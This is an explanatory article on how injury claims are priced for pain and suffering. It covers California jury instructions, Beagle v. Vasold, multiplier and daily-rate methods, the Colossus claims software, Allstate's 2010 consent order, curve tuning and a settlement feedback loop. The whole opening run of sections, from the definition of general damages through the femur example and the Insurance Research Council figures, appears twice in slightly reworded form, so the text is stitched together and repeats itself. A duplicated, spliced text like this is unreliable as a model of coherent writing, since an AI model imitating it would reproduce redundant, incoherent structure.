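# Software that puts a price on pain and suffering in injury claims

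## How an injury claim gets a price for pain

A person injured by someone else can usually claim two kinds of money. Special damages cover financial losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages. General damages cover harm with no bill or receipt, such as pain, distress and the loss of things the person used to enjoy. Lawyers also call these "non-economic" or "non-pecuniary" damages, and most people call them "pain and suffering". After a road accident, the money normally comes from an insurance company, and since the 1990s many insurers have used software to help decide how much to offer in general damages. The best-known program, Colossus, turns a coded description of an injury into a dollar range. Language models have recently started to do similar work for both insurers and claimants.

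People use software to price pain and suffering because nobody has a good way to calculate the amount by hand. California judges read juries a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress* (2025), which covers disfigurement, inconvenience, grief, anxiety and humiliation as well as physical pain. Judges tell jurors that "No fixed standard exists" for deciding the amount and that they must use the evidence and their common sense to reach a reasonable figure. Under a companion instruction, *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025), jurors enter that figure on the verdict form separately from economic losses.

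A court can look up a price for most damaged things, such as a smashed headlamp, but not for an injury. The Judicial Council of California reprints a passage from a 1994 appeal that reads, "There is no market price for a scar or for loss of hearing", because damages are not based on what someone would have accepted beforehand to suffer the harm. California courts instead use the amount that a reasonable person would think fair.

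In *Beagle v. Vasold* (1966), Carl Beagle, a passenger in a car that went over an embankment, asked for $61,025.18 in general damages. The trial judge forbade his lawyer to mention any sum to the jury, whether as a total or as an amount per day. The jury awarded $1,719.48 for everything, which was $342 more than his medical bills up to the trial. The Supreme Court of California held that the ban was a mistake. It also acknowledged, quoting a textbook, that turning pain into dollars is "only an arbitrary allowance, and not a process of measurement".

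### From the crash to the release

Most claims never reach a jury. An injured driver can make a first-party claim on their own policy or a third-party claim against the insurer of the person who caused the crash. General damages come up mostly in third-party claims, though a driver whose own policy covers accidents with underinsured motorists can also claim them under that coverage.

In a third-party claim, an adjuster, the insurer's employee who investigates the claim and negotiates its settlement, must decide whether the policyholder is legally responsible, whether the crash caused the injuries, and what the injuries are worth. This can take a long time. According to the Utah Insurance Department's *Filing an Auto Claim*, insurers usually won't settle an injury claim until treatment has finished. In Utah, the injured person's own policy pays the first $3,000 of medical costs in the meantime.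 The adjuster then makes an offer. If the claimant was partly to blame, the adjuster reduces the offer in proportion, so someone 20% at fault might receive only 80% of their damages.

A claimant who accepts an offer signs a release. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Filing a Claim with Another Driver's Insurance Company* stresses that the sum in the release is all the claimant will ever receive from the driver or the insurer. Illinois doesn't require an appraisal when the two sides disagree, so a claimant who refuses the offer must either use their own policy or sue the other driver, not the insurer. Only a judge or jury can make the final decision on the amount. An adult has two years from the accident to sue for an injury in Illinois and four in Utah.

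Juries rarely decide injury claims. In 2024, they resolved between 0.0% and 2.3% of tort cases (lawsuits over civil wrongs, including injuries) across the sixteen states and two territories that reported. These figures come from *How Low Can They Go?*, a digest of National Center for State Courts data by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group. They exclude claims that settled before anyone filed a lawsuit.

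Juries in Washington DC returned three verdicts in car-collision cases in 2025. DC Courts' *Auto Collision Jury Trial Verdicts* (2026) lists the last demand and last offer for each. The smallest verdict was $120,000, in a case where the plaintiff had demanded $80,000 and the defence had offered $33,061. The other two were $1,000,000, where the defence had offered nothing, and $892,700, where it had offered $500,000. All three verdicts exceeded the last offer, but claims tend to reach trial when the two sides are far apart, so these three cases are weak evidence about ordinary offers.

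### Whose side the insurer is on

Unlike a first-party claimant, a third-party claimant has no contract with the insurer. The Illinois Department of Insurance warns that the other driver's insurer has its primary obligation to its own policyholder, and the Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel's *Automobile Insurance* describes the company as "on their driver's side".

The difference also affects who can sue. Many US states let policyholders sue their own insurer for bad faith, meaning unreasonable handling of a claim. *Private Rights of Action for Unfair Claims Settlement Practices* (2023), a chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, shows that most states don't give third-party claimants this right. The exceptions include Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Montana and New Mexico, though New Mexico requires the claimant to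 finish the underlying lawsuit first. The regulators seem content with this. A drafting note in NAIC's model act on unfair claim handling, written for states to copy, describes the act as "inherently inconsistent with a private cause of action", so enforcement falls to the state's insurance commissioner.

Third-party claimants get some protection indirectly, through the insurer's duty to its policyholder. *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages of a Personal Injury* (Bonnett, 2005), a law review note that defends insurers' use of the program, traces how this duty developed. In an 1899 Maine case, an injured man offered to settle for $1,000 under a policy with a $1,500 limit. The insurer refused, the court awarded $1,000 more than the limit, and the policyholder had to pay the excess. Insurers could risk their customers' money in this way until courts began to impose a duty on them.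 In 1929 the Texas Supreme Court held that an insurer owed its policyholder due care in handling the case, after the insurer had refused to settle for $4,000 under a $5,000 policy and the judgment came to $14,107.15.

An insurer has a reason to take a third party's demand seriously when a trial verdict might exceed the policy limit. That reason mostly disappears when the claim is far below the limit, and the insurer's duty to its policyholder doesn't require it to pay the third party generously for an injury such as a sore neck.

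### One broken femur

Bonnett opens with an example of what adjusters and lawyers did before software, and what many of them presumably still do. A careless driver hits your car and breaks your femur, and surgeons put a rod in the leg. After a year of doctors and physical therapy, you are back to normal activities, with occasional aches. Your medical bills come to $35,000 and you lost $15,000 in wages, so your special damages are $50,000. The remaining question is how much you should get for the pain.

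One practice is to multiply the special damages by three, four or even ten and use the result as the settlement figure. Another is to set an amount for each day of treatment, say $100, $250 or $500, and add the special damages to the total. A third is to look up what local juries awarded for a similar injury, and Bonnett finds two verdicts from Ohio. The last column below subtracts the $50,000 to leave the part that pays for pain.

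| Method | Working | Total | General damages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | $50,000 × 3 up to × 10 | $150,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 to $450,000 |
| Daily rate | 365 days × $100 up to $500, plus $50,000 | $86,500 to $232,500 | $36,500 to $182,500 |
| Comparable verdicts | Two Ohio juries | $128,800 and $250,000 | Unknown: each plaintiff had different bills |

The highest total is nearly six times the lowest, but every multiplier and daily-rate total includes the same undisputed $50,000. The amounts for pain alone range from $36,500 to $450,000, a factor of twelve. All the methods overlap between $150,000 and $232,500, but mostly because each allows such a wide range that some overlap is hard to avoid.

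The multiplier can give odd results because it bases pain money on medical bills and lost wages. Bonnett compares a strained neck with a cracked rib. The bills may well be about the same, in which case the multiplier gives both people about the same pain money, though the one with the cracked rib hurts at every breath. If two people have the same injury and miss the same weeks of work, but one earns $15 an hour and the other $7.50, the wage part of the first person's pain money is twice the second's. And $5,000 of scans that find nothing wrong add as much pain money as $5,000 of treatment for a broken leg.

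The daily rate avoids those results but gives no basis for choosing the rate itself, such as $1 or $5 a day for a strained neck. In the femur case, it also treats every day of the year as equally painful and allows nothing for the aches afterwards. How large a request sounds also depends on the unit of time. The Supreme Court of California considered the objection that a lawyer could ask for a cent per second, which sounds like nothing. The opinion puts this at $86.40 a day and $31,536 a year, but both figures are a tenth of what they should be. The correct amounts are $864 a day and about $315,000 a year, which makes the objection stronger. By 1966, the court counted 21 jurisdictions that allowed lawyers to argue from a rate per unit of time and 11 that did not. It joined the majority, reasoning that a judge can always cut an unreasonable verdict.

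Verdicts come from the body that makes the final decision, but few claims reach one. Published verdicts also tend to be high, because winning plaintiffs' lawyers advertise them and defendants generally keep quiet. Bonnett complains that verdicts give an adjuster the best and worst cases but not the average.

The Insurance Research Council (2026), an insurance-industry body, studied 7.4 million auto injury claims that insurers closed with payment between mid-2017 and mid-2022. The average payment on a bodily injury claim rose from about $14,000 to more than $20,000. People with such claims received $2.00 in total for each dollar of medical bills, and the ratio rose from $1.80 in early 2018 to over $2.30 by mid-2022, according to the summary of *Auto Injury Insurance Claims*. At $2.00, the femur claim would total $70,000, including $20,000 for pain, which is less than any total in the table.

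I would not rely heavily on that figure, because the average covers all types of injury and the ratio's base excludes lost wages.

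## How an injury claim gets a price for pain

A person injured by someone else can usually claim two kinds of damages. Special damages cover financial losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages. General damages cover pain, distress and the loss of things the person used to enjoy, which have no bill or receipt. Lawyers also call these "non-economic" or "non-pecuniary" damages, and most people call them "pain and suffering". After a road accident, an insurance company normally pays, and since the 1990s many insurers have used software to help them decide how much to offer in general damages. The best-known program, Colossus, turns a coded description of an injury into a dollar range. Language models have recently started to do similar work for both insurers and claimants.

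Software is used to price pain because nobody has a good way to calculate the amount by hand. California judges read juries a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress* (2025), which covers physical pain and other harms such as disfigurement, inconvenience, grief, anxiety and humiliation. It gives jurors very little help in setting the amount. "No fixed standard exists", and they must decide on a reasonable figure using the evidence and their common sense. Under a companion instruction, *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025), they enter this figure on the verdict form separately from economic losses.

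A court can look up a price for most damaged things, such as a smashed headlamp, but not for a broken leg. California courts do not measure damages by the sum a person would have accepted beforehand to go through the injury. For that reason, according to a passage from a 1994 appeal that the Judicial Council of California reprints, there is "no market price for a scar or for loss of hearing". Damages are instead the amount that a reasonable person would think fair.

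In *Beagle v. Vasold*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1966, Carl Beagle sought $61,025.18 in general damages after a car he was riding in went over an embankment. The trial judge forbade his lawyer to mention any sum to the jury, either as a total or as a daily rate. The jury awarded $1,719.48 in total, $342 more than his medical bills up to the trial. The Supreme Court held that the ban was a mistake. It also conceded, quoting a textbook, that turning pain into dollars is "only an arbitrary allowance, and not a process of measurement".

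### From the crash to the release

Most claims never reach a jury. An injured driver can make a first-party claim on their own policy or a third-party claim against the insurer of the person who caused the crash. General damages come up mostly in third-party claims, though a driver can also claim them on their own policy if it covers accidents with underinsured motorists.

In a third-party claim, an employee of the insurer called an adjuster investigates the claim and negotiates the settlement. The adjuster has to work out whether the policyholder is legally responsible, whether the crash caused the injuries, and what the injuries are worth. This can take a long time. According to the Utah Insurance Department's *Filing an Auto Claim*, insurers will usually not settle an injury claim until treatment has finished. In Utah, the policy on the car that the injured person was in pays the first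 $3,000 of medical costs. After treatment, the adjuster makes an offer, reduced in proportion to the claimant's share of the blame, so someone 20% at fault might receive only 80% of their damages.

A claimant who accepts an offer signs a release, and the sum in it is all they will ever receive from the driver or the insurer, according to the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Filing a Claim with Another Driver's Insurance Company*. Illinois doesn't require appraisal when the two sides disagree, so a claimant who refuses an offer must either use their own policy or sue the other driver, not the insurer. Only a judge or jury can make the final decision on the amount. An adult has two years from the accident to sue for an injury in Illinois and four in Utah.

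Juries rarely decide injury claims. *How Low Can They Go?*, a digest of National Center for State Courts data from the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, shows that juries resolved between 0.0% and 2.3% of tort cases (lawsuits over civil wrongs, including injuries) in 2024 across the sixteen states and two territories that reported. The figures exclude claims that settled before anyone filed a lawsuit.

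Washington DC juries returned only three verdicts in car-collision cases in 2025. DC Courts' *Auto Collision Jury Trial Verdicts* (2026) lists the last demand and the last offer for each. In the smallest case, the plaintiff demanded $80,000, the defence offered $33,061, and the jury awarded $120,000. In the other two, the juries awarded $1,000,000 against an offer of nothing, and $892,700 against an offer of $500,000. All three verdicts exceeded the last offer, but claims tend to reach trial when the two sides are far apart, so these cases are weak evidence about ordinary offers.

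### Whose side the insurer is on

Unlike a first-party claimant, a third-party claimant has no contract with the insurer. The Illinois Department of Insurance warns that the other driver's insurer has its primary obligation to its own policyholder. The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel writes in *Automobile Insurance* that the company is "on their driver's side".

Policyholders and third-party claimants also differ in whether they can sue the insurer. Many US states let policyholders sue their own insurer for bad faith, meaning unreasonable handling of a claim. *Private Rights of Action for Unfair Claims Settlement Practices* (2023), a chart by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), shows that most states don't give third-party claimants a right to sue. The exceptions include Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Montana and New Mexico, though New Mexico requires the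 claimant to finish the underlying lawsuit first. The regulators seem content with this. In a drafting note to its model act on unfair claim handling, which states can copy, NAIC calls the act "inherently inconsistent with a private cause of action". The state's insurance commissioner enforces it.

Third-party claimants get some indirect protection through the insurer's duty to its policyholder. *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages of a Personal Injury* (Bonnett, 2005), a law review note that defends insurers' use of the program, describes how this protection developed. In a Maine case of 1899, the injured person offered to settle for $1,000 under a policy with a limit of $1,500. The insurer refused, the court awarded $1,000 more than the limit, and the policyholder had to pay the excess. Insurers could take this risk at their policyholders' expense until judges began to impose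 a duty on them. In a Texas case of 1929, an insurer had turned down a $4,000 settlement on a $5,000 policy, and the judgment came to $14,107.15. The state's supreme court held that the insurer owed its policyholder due care in handling the case.

An insurer has a reason to take a third party's demand seriously when a trial verdict might exceed the policy limit. That reason mostly disappears when the claim is small and well below the limit, and the insurer's duty to its policyholder doesn't require it to pay a third party generously for minor pain.

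### One broken femur

Bonnett opens with an example of how adjusters and lawyers priced pain before software, as many presumably still do. A careless driver hits your car and breaks your femur, and surgeons put a rod in the leg. After a year of doctors and physical therapy, you are back to normal activities, with occasional aches. Your special damages are $50,000, made up of $35,000 in medical bills and $15,000 in lost wages. The adjuster and lawyer still have to decide how much to add for the pain.

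One practice is to multiply the special damages by a factor of three, four or even ten and use the result as the settlement. Another is to set a price for each day of treatment, say $100, $250 or $500, and then add the special damages. A third is to look up what local juries awarded for a similar injury, and Bonnett finds two such verdicts from Ohio. The last column below shows the amount left for pain after subtracting the $50,000 in special damages.

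| Method | Working | Total | General damages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | $50,000 × 3 up to × 10 | $150,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 to $450,000 |
| Daily rate | 365 days × $100 up to $500, plus $50,000 | $86,500 to $232,500 | $36,500 to $182,500 |
| Comparable verdicts | Two Ohio juries | $128,800 and $250,000 | Unknown: each plaintiff had different bills |

The highest total is nearly six times the lowest. The spread for pain alone is wider, because every multiplier and daily-rate total includes the same undisputed $50,000. Without that amount, the values for pain run from $36,500 to $450,000, a factor of twelve. All the methods overlap between $150,000 and $232,500, but mostly because each produces such a wide range.

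The multiplier produces the oddest results. Bonnett compares a strained neck with a cracked rib. The medical bills may well be about the same, and if they are, the multiplier gives both people about the same money for pain, even though the one with the cracked rib hurts at every breath. A worker earning $15 an hour gets twice as much in lost wages as one earning $7.50 who misses the same number of weeks, and the multiplier carries that gap into the money for pain. Scans costing $5,000 that find nothing wrong bring in as much as $5,000 of treatment for a broken leg.

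The daily rate mostly avoids those results, but the method doesn't determine whether a strained neck is worth $1 a day or $5. In the femur case, it treats every day of the year as equally painful and assigns no value to the aches afterwards. The unit of time also affects how large the rate sounds. The Supreme Court of California considered the objection that a lawyer could ask for a cent per second, which sounds like nothing but comes to $864 a day, or about $315,000 a year. (The opinion gives $86.40 a day and $31,536 a year, which are ten times too low.) The court counted 21 jurisdictions that allowed lawyers to argue by the day and 11 that did not. It joined the majority, reasoning that a judge can always cut an unreasonable verdict.

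Verdicts have the advantage of coming from the court, which has the final say. But few claims reach a verdict, and the verdicts people hear about tend to be high, because plaintiffs' lawyers share their big wins and defendants generally keep quiet about theirs. Bonnett complains that verdicts give an adjuster the best and worst cases but not the average.

The Insurance Research Council (2026), an insurance-industry body, studied 7.4 million auto injury claims that insurers closed with payment between mid-2017 and mid-2022. The average payment on a bodily injury claim rose from about $14,000 to more than $20,000. People with such claims received an average of $2.00 in total for each dollar of medical bills, and the ratio rose from $1.80 in early 2018 to over $2.30 by mid-2022, according to the summary of the council's *Auto Injury Insurance Claims*. At $2.00, the femur claim would settle for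 $70,000, which is less than any figure in the table and includes only $20,000 for pain. This is a crude check, since the average covers every sort of injury and the ratio doesn't account for lost wages. Policy limits can also hold down a settlement. Illinois requires drivers to carry only $25,000 of injury cover per person, which is half of the femur claim's special damages, without counting pain.

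Bonnett favors Colossus because it makes the adjuster go through the medical records and enter details that a short account of the injury leaves out, such as other sprains and bruises, a hospital stay, or a permanent impairment. That seems right, but the note never gives a Colossus figure for the femur injury. The example is good evidence that the old methods give inconsistent figures, but it doesn't show that Colossus gives better ones.

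### What a valuation can aim at

Judging either an adjuster's rule of thumb or a computer program requires some idea of the right price for pain, and there are three to choose from.

A system can try to match past settlements, the sums insurers have paid for similar injuries. Colossus largely does this, using the insurer's own closed claims. Settlements are plentiful, but a settlement is the amount someone accepted, and people accept low offers for reasons unrelated to their injuries, such as the other driver's policy limit or the need to pay rent. An insurer that relies only on its own settlements may also be basing new prices on its own earlier offers.

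The software can instead try to predict what a judge or jury would award. That fits the legal position, since a failed negotiation ends up in court. But the cases that reach a verdict are few and unusual, and awards for the same injury vary a great deal, so somebody still has to decide which point in the range counts as the prediction.

The remaining target is a schedule, a published table or formula that fixes amounts, or ranges of amounts, for kinds of injury. England has one for whiplash. A legislature or other public body has already set the numbers, so there is nothing to predict, and the work is to match the injury to the right line. Schedules are easy to confuse with a rule in some US no-fault states, where drivers claim first on their own insurance regardless of blame. RAND's *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?* describes states whose law lists the injuries that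 qualify for general damages. Such a list determines who may claim for pain but doesn't set the amount.

The choice of target affects the other questions about these systems. A program could give the same injury the same figure no matter who enters it and still be wrong every time. Whether its offers are too low depends on the comparison, because an offer can match past settlements exactly and fall well short of what a jury would have awarded. The choice also affects whether a claimant, who in most states has no right to sue the other driver's insurer, can find out how the insurer reached its figure and contest it. Another question is whether the software should copy juries, which have little to go on, or apply amounts that a public body has set openly.

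## How Colossus turns an injury into a dollar range

According to *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, the Australian government insurer GIO was losing money in 1988 and asked a software firm named Computations to help it build Colossus to reduce claim payments. Mark Romano had run the program's tuning at Allstate's head office, but by 2012 he was campaigning against the way insurers used it. The developers' own paper, *Extending COLOSSUS to Cover Compensation for Future Economic Loss* (Beinat and Tsui, 1992), mentions no motive. It describes a mainframe expert system, a program that applies rules written down from specialists' knowledge. Continuum Australia (the later name of Computations) and GIO built it together for third-party claims, and it had been running in GIO's regions across New South Wales for over two years.

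Bonnett notes that an earlier program, P.I. Damages, also worked through a series of questions to reach a settlement value. A company called ComLaw was selling it to lawyers in 1983. Colossus caught on with insurers. Allstate was the first American insurer to test it and USF&G the first to use it, and others grew interested after the trade press reported large savings at USF&G. Allstate put it into use in 1995 and 1996. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) acquired Continuum in 1996. By 2002, twelve of the twenty largest insurers in North America used Colossus.

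CSC promoted Colossus as a way to make payouts on similar claims consistent. When Pekin Insurance of Illinois licensed it, CSC promised to do this by "reducing the subjectivity in the settlement process", according to Claims Journal (2005). *A Colossus in the room* (Conway, 2008) lists British users including Norwich Union, then the largest UK insurer, and Groupama, which signed a five-year deal after a nine-month trial. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, also adopted it.

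Insurers could choose from a few similar programs. Insurance Services Office sold Claims Outcome Advisor, Mitchell International sold Claims IQ, and Bonnett mentions another expert system called ICE. Mitchell also sold DecisionPoint, which instead works out how much of a medical bill the insurer will accept. Colossus was the market leader and the one that regulators examined, so its workings are much better documented than its rivals'.

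CSC became part of DXC Technology in 2017. DXC still advertises bodily injury evaluation as a function of its claims platform, *Assure Claims*, but may soon sell the business. Vinn (2026), in *DXC in Advanced Talks to Sell Insurance Software Unit for $2.4 Billion*, reported in October that the buyer would be Eldridge Industries, a private investment firm. The report doesn't mention Colossus, but the unit sells software to property and casualty insurers, so Colossus would naturally belong there. Kovar (2026), in *DXC CEO Fernandez*, reported that on October 29 DXC's chief executive confirmed "ongoing discussions" about the insurance business.

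It is less clear which insurers use Colossus in 2026. Romano and Hunter named 32 insurers in 2012, including Allstate, Farmers, Nationwide, Travelers and USAA, but their list mixes then-current users with former ones.

### Coding the injury

The fullest public description of Colossus is in an agreement that Allstate signed with state insurance regulators in 2010. The regulators had examined Allstate's use of the program and wanted management to oversee it more closely, though they did not identify institutional underpayment. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces the agreement with its exhibits. Romano and Hunter describe the adjuster's part in the process.

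The adjuster first collects the medical records and copies the relevant details onto a paper "dissection sheet", then opens a "consultation" in the software. Complicated injuries require a long version called the "directed interview". Common injuries such as whiplash can go through a shorter form.

The adjuster first picks the injury. Allstate's version had about 600 injury profiles, and a version that the British insurer Bishopsgate adopted had 720, according to Insurance Times. Each profile has a code, such as 7A01 for whiplash of the neck. An adjuster who doesn't know the code can search an index or, in the long version, use a diagram of the body.

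Next come the details of what happened to the person afterwards:

- the number of visits to each kind of medical specialist, and any gaps in treatment
- medication, scans, hospital admissions and physical therapy
- pain, restricted movement, and trouble with everyday activities or hobbies
- earlier injuries that the accident made worse
- any permanent impairment rating from a doctor

The adjuster then enters a final prognosis for each specialty. Code B means the complaint has resolved, while code D means the patient still has a complaint and will need more treatment. Romano and Hunter consider this choice critical to the final amount, with D producing a higher figure than B.

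About 10,000 rules operate on these entries. CSC advertised "more than 10,000 rules" in The Auto Channel's *Motorists Insurance Group Licenses CSC's COLOSSUS System* (1998), and the regulators gave roughly the same number twelve years later. According to Bonnett, the rules determine which question appears next, based on the answers so far, and how severe the injury is relative to others. The software also flags inconsistent entries and has a medical reference library where an adjuster can look up, for example, how long a particular injury usually takes to treat.

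The insurers that pay claims also help set the severity values Colossus gives to injuries. Romano and Hunter describe a "Knowledge Acquisition Session" at an annual meeting of Colossus users, where CSC and insurers' representatives decided on changes to injury codes and severity values. They call this collusion that antitrust law would forbid in other industries, though that is their allegation and not a court's finding.

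With rules like these, identical entries always produce identical severity, but two adjusters can still read the same file differently. Romano and Hunter give the example of a patient whose radiologist and neurologist both diagnose a herniated disc in the neck. The adjuster, who may have no medical training, might have been taught to look for compression of the spine. If the file doesn't mention it, the adjuster might code the injury as a soft-tissue strain, which substantially lowers the recommended range.

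The records also limit what an adjuster can enter, as lawyers for injured people realized early on. Bonnett cites a 2003 training video, *Secrets to Increasing Colossus Settlements*, that came with a sample letter advising new clients to document every activity their injuries had restricted.

### From severity points to an offer

The program adds up the injury's severity points, which are supposed to reflect how bad the injury is and run from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve then converts the total into a dollar range for general damages. The curve reflects what an insurer pays for an injury that bad in a particular place, and it is the only part of the calculation that contains prices.

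In 2010, Allstate had 119 such places, called tuning regions, with at least one in every state. It generally split a state into multiple regions when settlements for similar claims differed by more than 10% within the state. Two people with the same neck injury and severity points could therefore get different recommendations if they lived in different parts of one state.

After the conversion, the program does some plain arithmetic with numbers that the adjuster has typed in. It adds special damages, reduces the total by the claimant's percentage of blame, and subtracts any offsets, such as money the claimant has already received from another source. In the order that the agreement lists the steps:

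*recommendation = (general damages + special damages) × (1 − share of blame) − offsets*

Suppose the top of the curve's range for a sore neck is $5,000, and the medical bills and lost wages also come to $5,000. Together they make the high figure $10,000. If the adjuster decides that the claimant was 10% to blame, it falls to $9,000, and a $1,000 offset brings it to $8,000.

The adjuster also receives a low figure, usually 20% below the high one. With no reduction for blame or offsets, the range on the example claim would be $8,000 to $10,000. The claimant's bills are the same at either end, so if the 20% applies to the whole recommendation, the money for pain ranges from $3,000 to $5,000, and the low figure for pain is 40% below the high one.

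At Allstate, neither figure was final. A more experienced employee called an Evaluation Consultant reviewed the file with the adjuster and set an "Evaluation Range", and the adjuster negotiated within that. In the 2010 agreement, Allstate agreed not to require staff to settle solely on the software's value or to reward them for settling above or below it. Conway, a solicitor in Scotland, describes a much stricter practice there, in which insurers' representatives were "given a figure with which they are stuck".

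### What the program leaves out

Colossus deducts whatever share of blame the adjuster enters, without checking whether it is fair. It also accepts the adjuster's figure for special damages, so an insurer can first run medical bills through a repricing program such as DecisionPoint and enter the reduced total. Romano and Hunter complain that claimants aren't told about this. Allstate's version left even past wages to the adjuster, although Beinat and Tsui were already extending the Australian version to future lost earnings in 1992.

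Adjusters, rather than the software, also assess some other factors that affect a claim's value. At Allstate, they considered whether witnesses were credible, whether the crash caused the injury, and whether the policyholder had behaved especially badly, any of which may influence a jury.

According to Bonnett, as of 2005 Colossus did not cover post-traumatic stress disorder, dental injuries, scarring, deaths, or severe head injuries that affect thinking. Psychological harm is the most awkward omission for a program that prices general damages. In a 2001 Ohio case, a plaintiff argued that Colossus had not fully and fairly evaluated a psychological injury. By 2010, adjusters could enter an amount for disfigurement, so a scar could count towards the total, but a person had to choose the amount.

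Colossus also mostly leaves out court awards. Critics objected early on that it did not use jury verdicts. Allstate replied that it had considered them when it set its base values, and Bonnett adds that an insurer's closed claims would probably include a few that went to a jury. Conway argues that a database of recent court decisions, perhaps combined with judges' published guidelines, would greatly help in negotiations.

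### Setting and resetting the curve

A newly licensed copy of Colossus contained no dollar values. To produce the first curve, the insurer gathered its most experienced adjusters to agree on values for hypothetical injuries that CSC supplied. It then entered a sample of its settled claims into the program and compared the recommendations with what it had paid.

Prices change, so the insurer has to update the curve. This is tuning, and Exhibit D of the 2010 agreement sets out how Allstate promised to do it. Head office would start a tuning analysis every twelve to eighteen months, collect the claims closed since the last one on which adjusters had used Colossus, and calculate a payment rate for each region:

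*payment rate = total dollars paid ÷ total of the Colossus recommendations*

If a region's recommendations added up to $1,000,000 and Allstate paid $950,000, the payment rate was 0.95. The goal was a rate as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than 50% of claims closing above the recommendation. Allstate generally adjusted the curve when the rate fell below 0.98 or rose above 1.02, and could leave it alone otherwise. CSC proposed the new curve, but an Allstate manager made the decision.

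"The recommendation" could mean either end of the range. Exhibit D doesn't specify which one the payment rate uses, although it uses the high figure to screen for unusual claims. Romano, who did this work at Allstate, says payments are compared with the high figure. On that reading, a payment rate of 1.00 means that payments, on average, equal the top of the range.

Allstate also agreed to remove six classes of claim before calculating anything. Exhibit D lists the classes but not the reasons for removing them, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

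| Excluded claim | Likely reason | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate paid nothing | The claim has no settlement value to learn from | Raises the payment rate |
| Payment no higher than the special damages entered | The claimant got nothing for pain | Usually raises it |
| Claimant partly to blame | The payment reflects an argument about fault | Could go either way |
| Contribution (someone else paid a share) | Allstate's payment is only part of the claim's value | Usually raises it |
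| Disfigurement entered at $5,000 or more, or at half or more of the general damages recommendation | An adjuster chose much of the figure, not the curve | Could go either way |
| Payment at or above the policy limit | The limit may have set the amount, not the injury | Could go either way |

Most of these exclusions help claimants or are neutral. If Allstate had counted every claim it closed without payment, the rate would have dropped, lowering the curve.

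The policy-limit exclusion can remove either misleading data or useful evidence. On a policy with a $25,000 limit, if Colossus recommends $40,000 and Allstate pays the limit, the claim's rate is 0.63. That would wrongly suggest that the curve is too high, so leaving the claim out is sensible. But if Colossus recommends $18,000 and Allstate pays $25,000, the rate is 1.39, and leaving the claim out removes evidence that the curve is too low. The exclusion also reduces the already limited data on expensive claims, because serious injuries are the most likely to reach a limit. Most settlements fall below $15,000, according to Romano and Hunter, because soft-tissue injuries make up the bulk of claims.

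Allstate would run two further screens for unusual payments. It would first drop any claim whose ratio of payment to high figure was three or more standard deviations from the median. It would then flag any remaining claim where the payment was at least 50% above or below the high figure. Field staff had to review the flagged claims, and could remove one only if a factor that Colossus doesn't use had significantly influenced the payment. Head office would recheck at least 10% of the removals.

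Permanent impairments had a separate curve that used no settlement data. Experienced employees in each region agreed on dollar values for scenarios that CSC wrote, and CSC used those values to build a curve relating impairment ratings to dollars. Allstate expected to repeat this process at least every five years.

### The feedback loop

Tuning the software to match real payments is a limited check on its recommendations, because the recommendations also influence those payments. An insurer can end up using its own low offers to justify the next ones. Conway argues that, in the long run, the insurer always wins.

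A simple calculation shows how fast this could work. Suppose adjusters treat the high figure as a ceiling and settle at 95% of it on average. The payment rate is then 0.95, so the insurer lowers the curve until the rate is 1.00. Adjusters again settle at 95% of the new, lower ceiling. The table applies this to the earlier sore neck claim, which had $5,000 in bills and lost wages.

| Resets so far | High figure | Average settlement (95%) | Pain money within the high figure |
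|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $9,500 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $9,500 | $9,025 | $4,500 |
| 2 | $9,025 | $8,574 | $4,025 |
| 3 | $8,574 | $8,145 | $3,574 |
| 4 | $8,145 | $7,738 | $3,145 |
| 5 | $7,738 | $7,351 | $2,738 |

After five resets, the high figure is about 77% of where it started (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). At Allstate's pace of one tuning every twelve to eighteen months, five resets would take five to seven and a half years. The 77% doesn't account for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year and the resets were a year apart, the final high figure would buy only about 67% of what the first one did.

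General damages fall much faster, to about 55%, because the bills don't shrink and the whole cut comes out of the only part that the curve controls. This assumes that special damages count on both sides of the payment rate, which seems to be how Exhibit D works, and that every claim is split evenly between bills and pain. If the payment rate compared general damages alone, they would fall only to 77%.

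The calculation also assumes that the mix of injuries stays the same, that the insurer resets the curve all the way to 1.00 every time, and that none of the screens changes the average. The least realistic assumption is that adjusters can keep settling at 95% of the high figure however low it goes. At some point claimants refuse, hire lawyers or sue, and adjusters have to pay more than the software recommends. The payment rate then rises, and the same procedure pushes the curve back up. If adjusters settled at 105% of the high figure every time, five resets would raise that figure by 28%. Bonnett sees this upward correction as an advantage of tracking settlements, because the insurer learns that it has set the value too low when claims keep settling above the recommendation.

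The loop can therefore raise or lower the curve, depending on whether adjusters are free to pay more than the high figure and how often they do. If an insurer forbids it, the payment rate can reach 1.00 only if every claim settles at the top of the range, so the curve falls at almost every reset. Romano and Hunter make a similar complaint about using the high figure as the target, which they think pushes adjusters to settle below it. An insurer can also cut the high figures at once to 80% of what it has been paying by aiming for a payment rate of 1.25 instead of 1.00. Exhibit D required Allstate to aim for 1.00, so it could not do this.

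Several other parts of the agreement slow the loop. The band stops small gaps from accumulating, since an insurer that consistently pays 98.5% of the high figure has no reason to reset. But a 5% gap is outside the band, so the rules call for the adjustment that drives the loop. The ban on rewarding staff for settling below the software's value removes one cause of the gap. The Evaluation Range removes another, if the consultant who sets it is willing to go higher than the program.

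The 50% limit stops the insurer from drawing a curve so low that most payments exceed it. But the limit is tied to the insurer's own payments, so as they fall, the lowest curve it allows falls too. In the worked example, no payment exceeds the recommendation, so the limit is never tested.

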